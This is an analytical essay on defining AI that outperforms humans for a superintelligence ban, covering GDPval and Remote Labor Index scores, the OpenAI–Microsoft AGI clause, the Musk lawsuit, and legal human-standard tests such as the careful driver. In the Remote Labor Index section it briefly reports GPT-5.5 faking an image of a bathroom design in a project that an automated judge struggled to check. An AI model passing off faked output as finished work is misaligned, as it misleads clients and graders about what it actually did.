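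The share of work that a test appears to cover also depends on how finely the list divides work. The 220 tasks that OpenAI made public involve 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities (63%), but only 208 of the 1,470 more specific O*NET tasks that the paper counts (14%). A company could describe the same test as covering most kinds of work or only a small part of them.

### A fixed list or a moving one

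A task counts for less of the economy when automation makes it cheaper, so whoever drafts the definition has to decide whether to update the list of tasks. Suppose a small town spends $600 a day on bookkeeping and $400 on legal advice, and a system learns to do all the bookkeeping for $60. If the list keeps the old prices, the system does 60% of the work. If the list uses the new prices, total spending falls to $460 and the system's share is 13%, although the system is as capable as before.

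Freezing the list avoids this problem but makes the definition go out of date. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, so under a list from that year, tractors and combine harvesters might now count as outperforming humans at most valuable work.

The list of economically valuable work may already be changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that clients combine skills in new ways. AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The newsletter Import AI (2026) compares the growth of AI capability with that of human comparative advantage, the work that people are still relatively better placed to do.

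Updating the list of jobs as work changes wouldn't necessarily protect people's share of the work forever. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) points out that calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work would probably be general enough to learn new jobs as they appeared. If so, the choice of list affects when a system crosses the threshold more than whether it does.

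### GDPval

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From these they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. They used the company's GPT-4o model to classify tasks as digital or not, and counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, by weight, were digital. The 44 include film editors, concierges and police supervisors, but the test covers only the parts of these jobs that people do on a computer.

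Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

For the public tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess anyway, since OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When new experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost, they preferred it to the human's in about 23% of their ratings and considered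 it unfit for use, or worse, in about 29%.

When GDPval launched, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page of September 2026, does not include a GDPval score in its results. Artificial Analysis (2026) has run Astra on GDPval's tasks, but Brand and Burnham note that its version compares models only with each other, so it can't show whether Astra outperforms people.

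GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on this test, with 60% wins and 14% ties. A second professional of the same standard who also tied 14% of the time would win 43% and lose 43%, and so would score 57%, not 100%. GPT-5.2 Pro lost only 26% of the time, so it was clearly ahead of the professionals on these tasks. How ties are treated matters more for another version, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which won 50% and tied 21%. It did *at least as well* as the professional in 71% of comparisons, but whether it *outperformed* the professional in most of them depends on rounding.

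GDPval thus supports the fairly strong claim that leading models now usually do self-contained digital tasks better than an experienced professional. It is weaker evidence that these models are "highly autonomous", because someone has already worked out what needs doing and collected the files. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to find the missing context.

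### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index from whole, completed freelance projects. They bought work samples from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The final 240 projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and music. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, and the human versions cost $143,991 in total. Mazeika and colleagues classified the work with Upwork's categories because they found O*NET's less suited to freelance projects.

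A system receives the original brief and files and must deliver the complete project. Three evaluators then decide by majority vote whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but almost every project failed when the benchmark launched. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time, so the high agreement rate is weak evidence that evaluators could agree on borderline cases. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

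The best system at launch was an agent called Manus, which completed six projects, or 2.5% of the set. Together they were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so even if Manus had been free, using it for these projects would have lowered the cost of the whole set by only 1.2%. Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 completed five projects each, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more than Grok's.

By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In late October Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, listed Opus 5.5 first with 21.25% (51 projects), ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% (50 projects). A system would need to complete 121 projects to do "most" of them.

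Better models explain only part of the rise, because the test conditions also improved. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists an initial budget of $30 per project, and Brand and Burnham report that systems initially had one hour and little of the relevant software. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI agent to criticise the work. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the default.

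### One model, 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. A company could quote the first figure to argue that its model outperforms people at paid work, or the second to avoid a ban.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Written by professionals for the test | Completed freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
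| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Question for graders | Which is better, or is it a tie? | Is it as good as the freelancer's, and would a client accept it? |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Task length explains little of the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. An average Remote Labor Index project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task. If each project were equivalent to four GDPval tasks in a row, and GPT-5.5 had an independent 84.9% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete 0.849<sup>4</sup>, or 52%, of the projects. In the first GDPval results, models became less successful as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a person needed. Transcribing music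 is quick for a skilled professional, but models still fail at it, while they can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

The kind of work seems to matter more. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming, so the index leans towards images, sound and 3D models, which AI systems handle less well. GDPval leans towards research and writing, which they do well, and leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, talking to other people or a company's own software. Both exclusions are sensible for a test but probably push the scores in opposite directions. The tools may also have held systems back on the index. Brand and Burnham point out that the computers used for it ran Linux, for which programs such as Photoshop are not available.

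Missing context probably explains less of the difference, because both tests provide all the necessary information. Another benchmark in Brand and Burnham's review, APEX-Agents, mixes the relevant files with irrelevant ones. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and corporate law and take people only about two hours, but the best score in February was 30%. The irrelevant files aren't the only reason for the low score, because the benchmark's makers had also adjusted the tasks to make them harder for AI.

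The standard for passing also differs. On GDPval, a model can win with mediocre work if the professional's is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, the work must also be acceptable to a client, and one corrupt file can make an otherwise good project fail. Its evaluators know which version is the human reference, which might make them stricter with the other one. All-or-nothing grading can make a large difference to results. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of long professional tasks, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks but has an overall score of 77.4%, presumably because the overall score gives credit for partly completed work.

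Measuring how much each cause contributes would require grading the same deliverables under both rules, which would be slow because AI systems can't yet replace human graders. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human decisions on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human graders did. In one of the projects, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model, and current AI systems are bad at using the software needed to do that.

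A broader test might not give a clear date for crossing the threshold either. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. It finds that AI mostly improves continuously across many tasks rather than jumping ahead on a few. If so, the share of tasks a system passes will rise gradually past 50%, and the date will depend on how the tasks are weighted and what counts as passing.

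### Ability and adoption

Patwardhan and colleagues call measures of what AI does in the economy lagging indicators, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread after their invention. A regulator who used these measures to avoid the problems of testing what AI can do would face this lag.

Their own calculations show one reason for the delay. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a professional, but someone had to check it and redo the failures. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the time for review, *H* the professional's time and *w* the share of the model's work that is good enough, the expected time per task is

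$$T=M+R+(1-w)H$$

On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. With *w* at 39%, GPT-5's win rate in this analysis, *T* is about 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Even if *w* were 100%, the professional would work only about 3.6 times as fast, because they would still review everything. A company might therefore see only a modest benefit from a model that outperforms its staff at every task, at least until it trusts the model enough to stop checking its work.

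People may also adopt a tool that performs worse than a skilled human if it is good enough for its price. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch. This shows that people find it useful, but not that it outperforms skilled humans. People also find spellcheckers useful, though few spellcheckers outperform a good editor.

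Job losses seem like more direct evidence, but they don't show whether AI does the work better than the people who lost their jobs or just more cheaply. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The count misses cuts that companies made because of AI without saying so, and may include some they would have made anyway.

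Adoption figures have a more basic flaw when used to identify superintelligence. A newly finished system that its developer has not released has no customers and has replaced no workers, so by this measure it does none of the world's work, however capable it is.

A court could still use adoption as evidence about a particular task. If several hospitals had let a system read scans without supervision for three years, and their patients had done better than patients elsewhere, that would be more convincing than a benchmark score. But it would be evidence only about reading scans, and it would come too late for an inspector who has to decide in advance.

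## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract and the Musk lawsuit

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement in which valuable rights depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. They revised it several times, each time dealing differently with the vagueness of "AGI". Meanwhile, Elon Musk asked a court to rule that one of OpenAI's models was already AGI.

### A decision for OpenAI's board

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would raise money for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this and later announcements. *Musk v. Altman* (2024), Musk's complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, quotes a fuller description from OpenAI's website, which stated that AGI "is excluded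 from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

Under that wording, Microsoft could use earlier models but had no right to AGI. Willison describes a harsher clause, under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract wasn't public, so it is hard to tell which description is more accurate. Either clause would have denied Microsoft what might have been the most valuable result of its investment.

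OpenAI's website gave roughly the Charter's definition of AGI and added that the company's board "determines when we've attained AGI". The board could therefore always give an answer, even though nobody had specified the humans, the tasks or the test conditions. But because the board was OpenAI's own and the definition was loose enough to justify either answer, Microsoft had reason to worry about the board's motives.

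OpenAI could have declared AGI early to escape the licence, but Musk's lawyers feared that it would delay the declaration. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, who returned within days, and most of the board's members left. The lawyers alleged that Altman had picked the new members with Microsoft's approval, and that they lacked the expertise to judge whether OpenAI had attained AGI. They compared AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, which is always a day away, and predicted that the new board would keep putting off the announcement so that Microsoft could go on using OpenAI's latest models.

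### $100 billion in profits

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion. The Information based its report on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors.

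This test uses a dollar figure instead of a comparison with human performance, so nobody has to choose a human baseline or a list of tasks, and accountants rather than AI researchers could check whether it has been met. It also makes commercial sense, because it stops OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before the investors could earn their full return. But the $100 billion came from what OpenAI owed its investors, so there is no reason to expect a system to reach that figure at about the time it becomes better than people at most work.

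The $100 billion threshold is also hard to apply precisely, because the reported test concerns the *ability* to generate profits. OpenAI's accounts could show whether it had earned the money, but it could have the ability years earlier, so someone would have to forecast sales, prices and costs. The reported wording also sets no time limit. OpenAI could argue that a product making $2 billion a year already gave it the ability, since the product would make $100 billion if it lasted 50 years. The wording refers to "systems" in the plural, so a collection of narrow products might pass together, as under the 2019 survey definition that let machines qualify "collectively".

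Passing the test might not have been enough, because "only when" makes the profits a necessary condition. The board might still have had to declare AGI, and might have used the Charter's definition to do so.

### An independent panel

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* points out that this ended the board's sole power to decide.

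Several contract terms still depended on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, and that the revenue share agreement would remain in force until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

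The panel reduced the conflict of interest but did not change the definition of AGI. According to TechRadar, the announcement contained just one sentence about the panel's role, so outsiders could not tell what definition its members would apply. They would have had to resolve the same ambiguities as the board, and their interpretation could have been worth billions of dollars. Suppose OpenAI pays Microsoft $5 billion a year until the panel verifies AGI. If the panel would verify it in 2027 by counting tasks, but not until 2030 by weighting tasks by wages, the choice between these two readings of "most" would change OpenAI's total payments by $15 billion.

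The panel also couldn't start work until OpenAI declared AGI. That rule was reasonable for this contract, since OpenAI stood to gain from a successful declaration. The 2030 limit on research rights was useful too, because it put an end date on that part of any disagreement, though it didn't make AGI any easier to recognise.

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same.

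### Dates and a cap

Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI announced another revision of the agreement (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total.

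Willison concludes from this last phrase that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. The Decoder, a technology news site, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reach the same conclusion. This reading is sensible because a payment that continues regardless of technical progress can't stop when somebody verifies AGI. Both companies can now tell when the payments should end from the date and the payment record, without an expert.

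The vagueness of "AGI" in the contract's human-comparison clause may have been a minor or a major reason for OpenAI and Microsoft to renegotiate. Microsoft mentions certainty and greater predictability among the benefits of the new terms, but the companies also had other reasons. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through other cloud providers. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute a deal between Amazon and OpenAI.

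Legislators couldn't copy this solution by replacing the definition with a date. The companies used AGI to decide when certain rights and payments should end, and a date works just as well for that purpose. But a law that prohibits superintelligence needs a definition to specify what it prohibits.

### Musk asks for a ruling on GPT-4

Musk co-founded OpenAI and was one of its main early donors. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024, alleging that it had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity instead of shareholders. Among other things, he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", which would put the model outside Microsoft's licence.

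Musk's lawyers offered two main kinds of evidence, the first of which was exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and had scored 77% on the Advanced Sommelier exam. The lawyers concluded that it reasoned better than average humans and was more intelligent than them "on a wide variety of economically valuable tasks".

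That conclusion resembles the Charter's definition but falls short of it in several ways. A wide variety of tasks may be far fewer than most tasks. Answering exam questions doesn't show that a system is "highly autonomous", and passing the bar exam qualifies lawyers for paid work but isn't itself paid work. A score in the 90th percentile supports a claim about average humans but not about all humans. The 77% isn't a percentile, so by itself it doesn't show how many sommeliers GPT-4 beat.

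The second kind of evidence was a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had found GPT-4's performance "strikingly close to human-level" in fields from mathematics to law, and believed that one could reasonably view it as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. This was a clever choice of evidence because Microsoft would lose rights to GPT-4 if the model was AGI, and people tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interests. But the wording also helps OpenAI, which could argue that "close to" human level isn't above it and that an incomplete version of AGI isn't AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27% on their AGI scale, which also supports OpenAI's side.

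Musk also wanted the court to rule that a rumoured system called Q*, or other models OpenAI was developing, were AGI. His lawyers relied on a Reuters report that OpenAI staff had written a letter warning about Q*'s power, but admitted it was "not clear what Q* is". To grant this, a judge would have had to compare people with an unfinished system that nobody outside the company had tested. An inspector enforcing a ban on development would routinely face the same task.

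Another obstacle was that Musk was asking a judge to make a decision that the licence, to which he was not a party, left to OpenAI's board. His lawyers argued that the board was no longer independent. A judge who found that the board had acted in bad faith might have ordered it to decide again, without ruling on what AGI meant.

### Decided by the calendar

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Musk withdrew it, so the state court never made the rulings he had asked for. According to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), he refiled in federal court a few months after the first suit. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s chances against OpenAI look grim* that by October 2024 OpenAI had asked the federal court to dismiss that case too.

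The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day and dismissed the case.

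The jury therefore never had to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI or what the term means. Press reports of the verdict do not mention any ruling by the judge on the definition.

Musk said he would appeal. According to the Miami Herald, the judge warned that an appeal might be difficult because whether the time limit had run out was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Even a successful appeal would first reopen the question of when Musk should have sued.

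No judge in the case had to apply a human-comparison clause, so the case is not evidence that judges cannot do so. It does show how easily a civil case can end before the court reaches the definition, whether because the claim came too late, the plaintiff had no enforceable agreement, or the parties settled. A regulated company could litigate for years without learning more about what "outperforms humans" means.

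### The same words in a criminal law

In a prosecution, the definition is harder to avoid. If the crime is developing superintelligence, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant's system was superintelligence, or was going to be. The defendant can still win on other grounds, so a series of acquittals might leave the meaning unclear. But a court could not convict anyone without applying the definition to an actual system or plan.

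Criminal cases also have a higher standard of proof. In an ordinary civil case, a court can find that a system outperforms humans at most valuable work if it thinks this is 60% likely. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and 60% falls far short of that. A defendant whose system meets the definition on one reasonable reading but not on another would have a strong defence, because better experiments can't remove doubt about the wording.

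OpenAI and Microsoft could manage with a vague definition because they were able to keep it private, see how the technology developed and change the terms whenever both agreed, which they did twice in six months. A company subject to a criminal law can't negotiate with the prosecutor over what the offence is, and it needs to know what the law prohibits before it spends billions of dollars on training a model.

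A ban would also change a developer's incentives. OpenAI would have gained financially from AGI under the October 2025 terms, so it had a reason to announce it. A developer facing a ban would have strong reason to deny reaching AGI, and might ask for the same demanding definition that Microsoft would have wanted under the contract. A panel could still be useful to a regulator, but only if an inspector could call it in without waiting for the company to declare anything.

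If the panel had verified AGI too early, Microsoft would have lost money to OpenAI, whereas a mistake under a criminal law could send an innocent engineer to prison or allow a dangerous system to go ahead.

### Is Astra AGI?

OpenAI came closer than before to announcing AGI when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

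Under the October 2025 agreement, a formal declaration would have sent the matter to the panel and could have ended OpenAI's revenue share payments. If commentators are right that the companies dropped the clause in April, Brockman could use the term loosely in his remarks without triggering either consequence.

Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), which compares Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, points out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Both had been more specific earlier in the year, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Brockman, who then put himself at "70 to 80% there", expected an AI that would be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang had counted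 as AGI an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. This is also a financial test, with a threshold one hundredth of the one in the Microsoft contract.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which had given Astra the scores Brockman was celebrating, declined to call it AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied that it was AGI, while Forrester, a research and consulting firm, decided that it was. The table compares what each requires for AGI.

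| | Tasks | How much is enough | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost any task, with uneven performance | Personally thinks so |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring new skills | Any skill a human can acquire, as efficiently as a human | Makes no such claim |
| Marcus | Open-ended tasks in the real world, including a list of ten | More than one or two of the ten | No |
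| Forrester | Learning, collaborating and building tools | The lowest of four stages | Yes, "barely competent" |

Brockman and ARC Prize mainly disagree about the tasks. Brockman's tasks are things people already do at a computer, so good results on professional software count for a lot. ARC Prize cares about how much experience a system needs to learn something new. A system that learned every human skill but needed a thousand times as much practice as a person would fall short, so this standard concerns the test conditions as well as the tasks. ARC Prize's games test only part of this ability to learn. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the games measure a specific part of intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI.

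Marcus thinks high scores on known tests are the wrong kind of evidence for AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the model impressive but suspects that it will have many problems with open-ended tasks and do best where a machine can check the answer. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to definitions based on benchmarks or economically useful work in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They want AGI to mean flexible competence that carries over to unfamiliar situations, which they consider the term's original meaning. On their view, even a system that clearly met the Charter's definition might not be AGI.

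Marcus also has a list of ten tasks from a bet he made in 2024 with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He found that Astra met only one or two of them and that it "still falls short" by conventional definitions, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses him of changing standards. He had helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but now relied on the list from his bet, and several items on that list look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint about consistency is fair, but Astra could fall short of both standards.

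Forrester had published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. But its lowest stage requires only that a system work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with "general" and even harder to reconcile with the Charter's "highly autonomous". The firm also puts Astra just over the threshold for only two of its three criteria, and notes that the model loses what it learns during a session when the session ends.

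If a panel had to vote on Astra, the result could depend on who appointed it. Members who think like Brockman could verify AGI based on test scores that members who think like Marcus would find inadequate. More testing would settle part of the disagreement by showing whether Marcus's prediction about open-ended tasks is right, but it would not settle whether a system that needs close supervision should count as AGI.

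## Legal tests that already compare performance with a human standard

Officials and courts already compare performance with human standards when they apply the law on self-driving cars, patents and disability benefits, though never across all cognitive work. US tax and company law also has a long record of disputes about "substantially all", a phrase similar to the "essentially all" in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

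### The careful and competent driver

Section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Secretary of State also decides whether a vehicle passes.

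It is less clear who counts as a careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft principles, reports that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition. The consultation does place this driver above the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk.

That choice makes the evidence harder to find, because ordinary crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest. The consultation cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The department takes this as evidence that such cars do better than an average driver, but it is weaker evidence that they meet the standard in the Act.

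The department considered a numerical target, such as requiring self-driving cars to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to be as safe as a certain top percentage of them. It decided against one, partly because Britain will have too few self-driving cars in the short to medium term for the results to be statistically significant. Collision figures also come too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road in the first place.

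The draft instead has ten principles, mostly about behaviour that an examiner can observe, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It says any comparison with people should use data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the traffic rules. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison with drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This baseline is more concrete because an official could find such people and watch them drive.

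The British standard has no record of disputes yet. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the final principles still need Parliament's approval. The trade association supports the standard but wants more guidance on how to apply it.

Other countries are adopting similar wording. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A UN official expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

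### A driver made of numbers

An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157, shows how far one can define such a driver by calculation. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty record (United Nations, 2020).

Under vehicle rules published in 2023 by UNECE, a UN commission, an automated driving system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex uses a simulation of a competent and careful human driver to distinguish preventable collisions from unpreventable ones.

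Suppose a car with such a system travels at 90 km/h (25 metres per second), and a car in the next lane cuts in at a steady 54 km/h (15 metres per second), so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The annex's first model driver notices the cut-in once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The table shows how much the gap then shrinks before the two speeds match.

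| What the model driver does | Value in the regulation | Gap used |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates the risk | 0.4 seconds | 4.0 m |
| Gets ready to brake | 0.75 seconds | 7.5 m |
| Builds up to full braking | 0.6 seconds | 5.5 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s² | 3.9 m |

The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres at the moment of noticing. If the gap is smaller, the crash counts as unpreventable under this model. If the drafters had allowed another quarter of a second to get ready to brake, the driver would need 2.5 metres more, and more crashes would count as unpreventable.

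The main text of the regulation also has a simpler rule for cut-ins. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed $v_{rel}$. The system must avoid a crash if

$$\mathrm{TTC}>\frac{v_{rel}}{2\times 6\ \mathrm{m/s^2}}+0.35\ \mathrm{s}$$

when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, provided that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. In the example, the right-hand side is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres.

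The two gaps apply at different moments. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.9 metres wide and drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, those moments are about 0.7 seconds apart, and the model driver's 21-metre gap shrinks to about 14 metres in that time. So at gaps between roughly 12 and 14 metres, the system has to avoid a crash that the model driver couldn't. According to the annex, a system may be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards.

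A national type-approval authority decides whether a system passes by examining the manufacturer's documents and verifying them with its own spot checks and tests. Two authorities that run the cut-in calculation will get the same answer, but they may interpret the word "careful" differently.

But they could both get the wrong answer, because the model may not drive like a careful person. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) took 38 real cut-ins in which American drivers had narrowly avoided a crash, removed each driver's reaction, and simulated how the regulation's two models would respond.

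The first model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked, typically by half a second, and crashed in three. The second model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than people did, and once reacted to a car two lanes away. The regulation's two models of a competent and careful driver therefore set different standards. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the first model's values.

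The sample is small, and two thirds of the drivers were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were probably no better than average. That makes the first model look worse, since a careful driver should brake at least as early as these drivers did.

### The person of ordinary skill

Under US law, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", meaning in the relevant technical field. Courts presume that this fictional person knows all the relevant earlier work, which no real engineer does, but not that they are unusually inventive. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court added that they are "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton".

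To fix the level of skill, courts consider several factors, which the federal appeals court for patents listed in *Environmental Designs v. Union Oil* (1983):

- the inventor's education;
- the kinds of problems that arise in the field;
- earlier solutions to those problems;
- how quickly people in the field innovate;
- how sophisticated the technology is;
- the education of people who work in the field.

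A judge might conclude, for example, that the person has a degree in mechanical engineering and two years' experience.

The choice of human standard can decide a case. *Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007) concerned a patent on treating ear infections by putting an antibiotic directly into the ear. The trial judge compared the invention with what a paediatrician or general practitioner would know, and upheld the patent. The appeals court considered the same invention and earlier research, but ruled that the right person for the comparison was someone who develops such treatments, or an ear specialist with training in drug formulation. The invention would have been obvious to that person, so the patent was invalid.

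A patent examiner makes the comparison first. If someone later challenges the patent, administrative judges at the patent office or a judge and jury repeat it. They rely on earlier patents and papers, expert witnesses paid by the parties, and indirect signs such as whether others had tried and failed to solve the problem. Nobody tests how many engineers can solve it. Obviousness is one of the most common grounds for challenging a patent, although most patents never reach a court.

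This baseline also changes as ordinary engineers get better tools. In 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for public comments on how AI might change the level of ordinary skill. Morris and colleagues left open a similar question about whether people may use AI when researchers compare their performance with a system's.

### Work that exists in the national economy

The US disability benefits test comes closest to covering all paid work. A claimant qualifies only if a medical condition prevents them from doing their previous work. Given their age, education and experience, it must also prevent them from doing any other substantial work that exists in significant numbers in their region or in several regions of the country. The test assesses their ability to work, so it doesn't matter whether there is a vacancy nearby or whether any employer would hire them.

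If the Social Security Administration turns down a claim, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. At the hearing, the judge usually asks a vocational expert to consider a hypothetical person with the claimant's limitations. The expert names jobs that this person could do and estimates how many exist.

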